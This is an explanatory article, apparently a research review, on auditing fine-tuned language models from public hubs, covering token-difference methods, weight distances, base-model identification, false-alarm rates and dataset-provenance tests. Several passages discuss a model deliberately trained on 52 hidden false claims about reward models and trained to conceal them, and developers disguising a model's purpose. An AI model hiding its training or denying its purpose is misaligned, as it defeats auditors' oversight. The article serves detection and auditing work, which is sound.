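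Counting also helps when fine-tuning affects only some positions. Suppose a model fine-tuned on mixed data shifts towards cookery by 1 unit at one position in ten, while the web text in the mix shifts it by 0.5 units in an unrelated direction at every position. The average difference then contains 0.1 units of cookery and 0.5 of the unrelated shift, so its cosine similarity with the cookery direction is only about 0.2. The tokens read from it may have little to do with food. But if "cake" is among the 100 most boosted tokens at one position in ten, Diff Mining will count it 3,000 times over 30,000 positions.

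That can be enough to put a token near the top of the list. For the model trained on number sequences, "cats" was the most frequent token, yet it was among the 100 most boosted tokens at only 11.7% of positions.

The two methods also read different layers, which could explain some of the gap. This can't explain the whole gap, because averaging the final scores instead of counting worked badly.

Mixing also creates a new problem for Diff Mining. As the share of web text rose, the method often listed pornographic and vulgar tokens. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the web text contains such language, and that further training on it may undo earlier training that had suppressed it. An auditor could easily mistake this side effect for the model's specialism.

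### One model with many subjects

A different kind of mixture comes from an auditing exercise in which researchers had to uncover a model's hidden training. The developers trained the model to believe 52 false claims about reward models, which score the answers of other AI models during training. These included claims that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and that they penalise a particular feature of the programming language Kotlin. The developers then trained the model to hide all this. Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to an open replication based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and found tokens related to at least a third of the claims.

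The counts fit the idea that what the training samples share leaves the most constant trace. All the claims concern AI, and on ordinary web text "AI" was among the 100 most boosted tokens at 60.6% of positions. "Kotlin" and "chocolate", which each relate to only one claim, were among the top 100 at 14.9% and 12.5% of positions.

The choice of text matters more when a trace is not constant. On multilingual text, "color" rose to the top of the list, which matches a claim that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word. On school mathematics problems, "odds" appeared near the top, which matches a claim about how to write probabilities. An auditor who used only English web text might have missed both.

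The figure of one third probably overstates what an auditor would discover. Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens against a list of the 52 claims, which cover so many subjects that a common word such as "math" or "iron" has a good chance of fitting one. The tokens also don't reveal the claims themselves, so an auditor who saw "chocolate" might guess that the model specialises in desserts.

### Broad and semi-narrow fine-tuning

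Minder and colleagues found that chat tuning, which turns a pretrained model into a general assistant, left little or no detectable trace. This fits their explanation, because the training conversations cover many subjects. But samples on varied subjects can still share a style, so broad training may leave a clear trace of that style but no trace of a domain, as in the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

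Models adapted to a professional domain fall between these extremes. Minder and colleagues examined vision-language models (which process images as well as text) that other researchers had adapted to particular domains. They call this training semi-narrow, and found that the traces were weaker but still partly detectable.

This is probably the closest of their tests to the usual case on a public hub. A medical model's training data might include exam questions, research abstracts and conversations with patients, which share a broad subject but differ in most other ways. But the evidence for this kind of training is limited. Results from vision-language models may not carry over to text-only models, and a partial trace could mean anything from a clear hint of medicine to a few ambiguous words.

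### Comparing with the pretrained model

Many developers start from a chat model, which is itself a fine-tuned version of a pretrained model. If an auditor subtracts the pretrained model's activations, the result contains two changes:

h_ft − h_pretrained = (h_ft − h_chat) + (h_chat − h_pretrained)

The difference between a fine-tuned chat model and its pretrained model includes both the developer's fine-tuning and the earlier chat tuning. When Minder and colleagues used pretrained models as the reference, agents could still identify the false facts introduced by fine-tuning, even though the chat tuning might be expected to hide them.

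They conclude that the narrow training dominates the earlier chat tuning, and relate this to catastrophic forgetting. But the same result could occur without the narrow training overwriting anything. If chat tuning leaves almost no readable tokens of its own, words about cakes could dominate even if chat tuning's contribution is large.

None of these models was fine-tuned on data mixed with web text. Mixing would shrink the first bracket but not the second, so using the wrong reference might do more harm for a model with a weak trace.

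### What an empty result means

If the lens finds nothing, the model may have no specialism, or it may have learned one alongside general text, as Qwen and Gemma did with the false facts. Other causes are also possible, since the lens missed the training subject of most of Brzozowski and colleagues' reasoning models, including ones trained on a single dataset.

An empty result is more reassuring when the method usually succeeds on models of that kind. Suppose an auditor tests 100 models, 50 of them specialised, with a method that never reports a specialism where there is none. If the method detects 45 of the specialised models, 55 models give an empty result, and five of those (9%) are specialised. If most of the specialised models were trained on mixed data and the method detects only five, 95 models give an empty result, and 45 of those (47%) are specialised, which is barely lower than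 the 50% among all the models. An auditor usually can't tell which case applies, because the missing part of the training record includes the proportion of general text.

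## Auditing models on public hubs

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face. Developers added about 1.15 million models in 2025, compared with about 100,000 in 2022. The researchers used a tool to collect whatever documentation it could find for the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. It found a licence for 73% of them but a declared dataset for only 39%. It filled in the field for a model's domain for only about 0.01%, though it may miss domains that developers mention only in passing.

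Most documentation is in model cards, the pages where developers describe their models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card, but the cards varied in quality.

Estimates of how many models across the whole hub have a model card conflict. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% have one, with a median length of 238 words. Similarly, *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) reports that over 31% lacked a card in March 2025. But *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) puts the share without a card at over 50% in one passage and over 60% in another. The 67% figure is probably more reliable because it comes from an analysis of about 1.25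 million cards.

A developer may publish a model card without disclosing the training data. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 159,000 models in which only 14% of developers disclosed it.

An auditor examining a poorly documented model should read its model card last, except to check whether it names the base model. Someone who has just read "medical assistant" will tend to see medicine in an ambiguous list of tokens.

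### Establishing the base model

A LoRA adapter's configuration file normally names its base model, but a full set of weights may come with no such record. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models on the hub have a record of their parent, the model they were made from.

A short list of candidate base models is often enough, because many fine-tunes come from a few families. The analyst firm Constellation Research cites a 2026 Hugging Face report of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. The number of layers, activation length and vocabulary size usually narrow the list to a few releases.

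Statistical profiles of the weights can also suggest a family. Ye and colleagues found that their two fingerprints looked similar within the Llama, Qwen and SmolLM2 families and different between them. But the profiles of Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters have nearly the same shape, so they can't show which release a developer started from. For that, an auditor can measure the distance to each candidate directly:

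d = |W_f − W_b| / |W_b|

Here W_f is the unknown model's weights, W_b is the candidate's, and |W| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The weights of two unrelated models should be nearly perpendicular, so if their magnitudes are similar, the distance is about √2, or 1.41. If an unknown model were 1.41 from a model in another family, 0.051 from a pretrained model and 0.010 from that pretrained model's chat version, the chat version would be the likely parent.

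The distance is the same in both directions, so it can't be used to distinguish a parent from a child. The closest candidate might also be another fine-tune of the same base. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), also led by Horwitz, addresses this problem for whole collections of models. The method computes the distance between every pair to find close relatives, then works out which model in each related pair came first. This last step requires knowing which stage of training, such as pretraining or fine-tuning, separates them.

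The researchers worked with a graph of over 500 models. Their success at that scale doesn't show how accurate the method would be on a whole hub. Storing millions of models and computing the distances between them would also take far more resources. The method assumes that each model has one parent, and the researchers tried it on merged models only in a preliminary experiment.

That assumption matters for language models because, according to Horwitz and colleagues, developers merge them about 35 times as often as vision models. Suppose a developer averages the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base, each 0.010 away from it in perpendicular directions. The merged model is then about 0.007 from the base and from each fine-tune, and a tie like this suggests a merge. If the auditor only wants to know what fine-tuning added, the shared base is still the right reference.

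### Checking that the models match

An auditor can compare weights or activations only if the fine-tuned model and its base have the same architecture, and logits only if they have the same tokenizer. To check the tokenizers, the auditor can run both on a few pages of text, including code and other languages, and compare the token IDs. Developers sometimes add tokens, such as markers for a new chat format. The auditor can leave these out of the comparison if the original tokens have kept their IDs.

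Rounding can also make a model's weights differ from those of its base. Many uploads are quantised, meaning that the developer has rounded the weights to save memory. Constellation Research's quotation lists Unsloth, an account that publishes quantised and ready-to-tune copies of other developers' models, as the third-largest source of derivatives. A fine-tune may therefore descend from a rounded copy of the base model. The auditor should measure how far a rounded copy of the base, with no fine-tuning, differs from the original. If the unknown model differs from the original by no more than that, the difference may be only rounding error.

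### Computing vectors and comparing them with known models

Weight features are convenient for sorting a large collection of adapters and finding near-duplicates. Delta Activations are better for grouping models by domain, since they clustered far better than raw weights or text in Xu and colleagues' tests. Generated text works when the auditor can't access the model's weights or activations, and in Rane's small test, predictions based on it were the same at three LoRA ranks.

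The methods also fail in different ways. If every high-rank adapter gets the same label, the weight classifier is probably responding to rank. An auditor can check the activation method by computing a vector from each half of the probe prompts. If the two vectors have different nearest neighbours, the result depends too much on the prompts. Generated text can mislead when a model has learned a distinctive answer format, so the auditor should read some of the answers before accepting a label.

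To infer a model's domain from its vector, the auditor needs a reference set of models with known domains. These should have the same base as the unknown model. Each domain should be represented by models trained on several datasets, because a classifier trained with only one medical dataset may recognise only that dataset. The set should also include general assistants and models from domains outside the list. Otherwise the classifier has to choose one of the listed domains even when none fits.

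One set of reference models can serve many audits because many fine-tunes share a base model. In July 2025, Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B on Hugging Face and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B. An auditor could take reference models from the hub, but their labels would depend on documentation that may be unreliable. Auditors can be sure of the labels if they train the reference models themselves, but those models vary less than real uploads.

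Auditors can also label an undocumented model using its documented relatives. In a group of 17,500 models descended from Mistral-7B, Horwitz and colleagues had scores on a truthfulness benchmark for only 300. They estimated each missing score by averaging those of the model's nearest relatives in the family tree, and report that this worked surprisingly well. The same approach would be less reliable for identifying a model's domain. Fine-tunes of one base can cover medicine, law and fiction, so a close relative may have a different specialism.

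Before using the reference set, the auditor should test it on models fine-tuned on held-out datasets, as Rane did. This test can also give a cut-off for similarity. If medical models from unseen datasets usually have a cosine similarity of at least 0.4 to their nearest medical reference, a model with a similarity of only 0.1 should count as "no match", even if it is less similar to every other domain.

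### Getting a description and testing it

Kocher and colleagues recommend Diff Mining as one of the first steps in any audit. If its tokens are hard to interpret, Contrastive Decoding Diffing or the Activation Difference Lens can produce readable text. The resulting description can also show whether a classifier has assigned an unfamiliar specialism to the wrong category.

When this stage fails, it often still produces a plausible answer. The tokens may reflect a writing style, or words that any further training on web text would boost. A useful control is to run the same method on a few general-purpose fine-tunes of the same base and ignore the tokens that appear for all of them. The auditor should also repeat the analysis on different texts, since some tokens appear only in a particular language or context.

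The auditor can then treat the description as a hypothesis and test it by querying both models. If the description suggests veterinary medicine, the questions should cover veterinary medicine, human medicine and unrelated subjects. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote each answer should compare the answers. A difference confined to veterinary questions supports the description. If the fine-tuned model answers every question in the same new style, the auditor may have mistaken a change in format for a specialisation in a subject.

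An auditor with access to probabilities can run a more sensitive test by measuring how well each model predicts recent text from the suspected domain and from other domains. Suppose fine-tuning lowered the average loss per token by 0.30 on veterinary articles and by 0.10 on human medicine, but did not change it on contracts. This would suggest that the fine-tuned model specialises in veterinary medicine, even if the two models' answers looked alike. An equal improvement in every domain would be evidence against that specialisation.

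The auditor compares the finding with the model card only at this stage. If the card also describes a veterinary assistant, the audit has added independent support. If the card doesn't mention a purpose, the audit has supplied one, subject to any remaining uncertainty. A contradiction is a reason to recheck both, but it doesn't prove deception, because the developer may have uploaded the wrong file or copied the parent's card. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* cites earlier work showing that cards within model families tend to become shorter and more standardised, through templates or automatically generated text.

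### How many flags are right?

When an auditor searches a whole hub for one domain, false positives can outnumber correct detections, because most models will not specialise in that domain. In a hypothetical search of 10,000 models, 100 specialise in the domain. The method detects 75% of the specialised models and wrongly flags 5% of the others, so it would flag 75 specialised models and 495 others.

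| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the domain | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Doesn't have it | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 570 | 9,430 | 10,000 |

Only 75 of the 570 flags (13%) are correct. A flag is useful because it raises the chance that a model specialises in the domain from 1% to 13%, but that is too low for an auditor to treat the flag as a finding.

A second test on the flagged models would remove many of the false alarms. With the same two rates and independent errors, it would keep about 56 of the 75 correct flags and 25 of the 495 false ones, so 69% of the remaining flags would be right. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent. For example, both a classifier and Diff Mining could mislabel a model trained on short stories set in hospitals as medical. Adding the second test would also make the search miss 44 of the 100 specialised models instead of 25.

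The 75% is realistic for medicine, where Rane's output classifier identified six of eight models correctly. The false alarm rate is harder to establish because Rane's collection has only 28 non-medical models. Even if a classifier flagged none of them, the true rate could be as high as about 10%, because the upper 95% limit after n results with no false alarms is roughly 3/n. Showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 non-medical models with no false alarms, and more if many of them shared datasets.

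### Watch the Weights on published models

Zhong and Raghunathan applied their weight-based method to three popular chat models (OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). They ran each model on the same million conversations. For each direction taken from the weight difference, they collected the ten conversations with the highest cosine similarity and the ten with the lowest. GPT-5.1 then described in at most ten words what these conversations had in common. The researchers searched the resulting descriptions, more than a thousand per model, for keywords.

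| Keyword | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| "math" or "formula" | 15 (1.5%) | 23 (2.1%) | 64 (5.3%) |
| "emoji" | 1 (0.1%) | 26 (2.3%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| "politi" (as in "political") | 0 | 6 (0.5%) | 0 |
| "Midjourney" (an image generator) | 3 (0.3%) | 5 (0.4%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| "multilingual" | 507 (49.8%) | 745 (66.5%) | 574 (47.1%) |

Zhong and Raghunathan interpret these counts as signs of what each developer emphasised in fine-tuning, but some of the counts may instead reflect the content of the conversations. "Multilingual" appears in about half or more of the descriptions for every model, which could easily happen if the conversations include many languages. Midjourney prompts also turned up for all three models, as they would if people often asked for them in those conversations.

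The researchers checked two of the findings against the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the word "first", which they took as a sign of step-by-step reasoning, appeared in 77% of Qwen's answers, 70% of Llama's and 30% of OLMo's. These results agree with the keyword counts, but the tests compared the three chat models with one another, not with their base models, so they don't show that fine-tuning caused the differences.

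Zhong and Raghunathan could check only their findings about OLMo against training data, because its developers have published the data. They sampled 3,000 examples from its two fine-tuning datasets and had GPT-4o-mini label their subjects. This confirmed that both datasets contained Midjourney prompts, though at 0.10% and 0.13% they were only a handful of the sampled examples.

The number of directions that matched a topic did not correspond to the amount of data on that topic. Midjourney prompts, emoji and Chinese ideological content were about equally common in the data, but Midjourney prompts matched three directions, emoji matched one, and Chinese ideological content matched none. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the data and matched no directions. Mathematics made up between 4.8% and 7.7% and matched only 15.

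Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a subject may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. They point out that OLMo solves only 8.5% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, whereas Llama 3 8B Instruct solves 80.6%. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that an auditor can't use the method to estimate what a model's training data contained, because a subject that made up one example in twenty could leave few signs.

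Which descriptions an auditor highlights also matters. Zhong and Raghunathan named marketing strategies as a focus of fine-tuning in the abstract of their earlier version, but named mathematics and emoji in the later one. In the later results, "marketing" appears in only two to five descriptions per model. An auditor choosing from a thousand descriptions should decide in advance what would count as a specialism.

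### The model with 52 hidden claims

The Llama 3.3 70B model trained on 52 false claims about reward models allows a stricter check, because researchers know exactly what its developers meant to teach it. The hidden training is also hard to uncover, and some teams of human auditors in the original auditing exercise failed to do so even after tens of researcher-hours. Diff Mining's tokens matched about a third of the claims.

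An auditor who counted tokens by subject without the list of claims might still have wrongly concluded that the model specialised in chemistry or programming. Of the 50 highest-ranked tokens, eight were "atomic" or the names of chemical elements, such as "aluminum", "iron" and "sodium". All eight relate to one claim, that reward models prefer answers giving an element's atomic number in brackets. Five programming languages, including Kotlin and Perl, also ranked in the top 50.

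Variants of "AI" took the first four places, so the highest-ranked tokens correctly indicate the model's specialism. Rank is therefore a better guide to the overall subject here than the number of related tokens. To interpret the chemistry tokens, an auditor could ask both models about aluminium and compare the answers. If only the fine-tuned model kept adding atomic numbers, the tokens would seem to reflect one odd habit rather than a specialism in chemistry.

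### Finding a domain is not proving that a dataset was used

A company that owns a medical dataset may want to know whether a developer fine-tuned a model on it without permission. Showing that the model specialises in medicine wouldn't settle this, because the developer could have used other medical data. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a test for whether a model was fine-tuned on a particular dataset.

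In their example, a developer fine-tunes a Qwen3-4B model on about 7,000 conversations between patients and doctors from HealthCareMagic, an online clinic, but claims to have used only synthetic conversations generated by ChatGPT. Both datasets are medical, so a perfect domain classifier would give the same answer whether or not the claim was true.

The test needs a reference sample from the owner's dataset, but only generated text from the model. It has three steps:

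1. Generate text from the model, building on its own most likely outputs so that outside prompts don't influence the content.
2. Measure how similar this text is to the reference sample in both meaning and choice of words.
3. Use a statistical test to decide whether the similarity is too great for a model that never used the dataset.

Word choice distinguishes one medical dataset from another. Terms such as "query" and "ChatDoctor" were distinctive of the clinic's data, and they remained distinctive in model outputs even when the developer paraphrased the data before training or trained a second model to imitate the first. An auditor trying to identify a model's domain would want to ignore such words, since they aren't characteristic of medicine in general.

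Membership inference, a more common approach that tests whether particular examples were in the training data, failed in the same scenario. A lower score is supposed to indicate training data, but after paraphrasing, the clinic's data scored 0.411 on average and the synthetic data scored 0.115, so the test identified the wrong dataset. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the synthetic text, which is easy for the model to predict even without training on it.

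They report that their method beat existing ones on medical and legal models, even when the developer tried to hide the source. The method's conclusion depends on the alternatives considered. They formally define an innocent developer as one who uses data statistically independent of the owner's. If someone else had legitimately collected conversations from the same clinic, a model trained on those might also fail the test.

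Rane's near-perfect dataset recognition doesn't prove that a model was trained on a particular dataset either. The classifier had to choose among 18 datasets, so it would have assigned one of them even to a model trained on a different dataset. Before accusing a developer, an auditor would need comparison models trained on the most similar datasets available, and would need to measure how often those models produce false matches.

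### Privacy and concealment

Methods that recover more of the training data create more risk for the people described in it. A label such as "medicine" reveals little about any patient, but a generated passage could include a name or a case history from the fine-tuning data. Huang and colleagues argue that the fingerprints used in their audit could also help an attacker extract training data or infer facts about the group of people it describes.

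An auditor who only needs to know the domain can reduce this risk by trying a classifier or a token list first and generating passages only if those fail. Published audits should leave out passages that might contain personal details. Even a domain label can be sensitive if the developer is a small clinic or a law firm with few clients.

Most developers who document their models poorly probably have nothing to hide, but some may want to disguise what a model is for. They could name a false base model, write a misleading model card or change the weights to make comparison harder. Mixing in general text, which many developers do for ordinary reasons, can also weaken the traces of fine-tuning. These are reasons to establish the base model from the weights, even when the card names one.

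Diff Mining's results on the model with 52 hidden claims suggest that training a model to deny its purpose may not be enough to hide that purpose.

Huang and colleagues argue that a developer can hide only so much, because a model must retain the patterns in its training data to be useful. This reasoning applies only partly to domains. A useful legal model must behave differently from its base on at least some legal text, but not necessarily on the neutral prompts or general web text that Delta Activations and Diff Mining normally use to find traces. When concealment is a serious possibility, an auditor should therefore also compare the two models on text from each domain whose concealment would matter.
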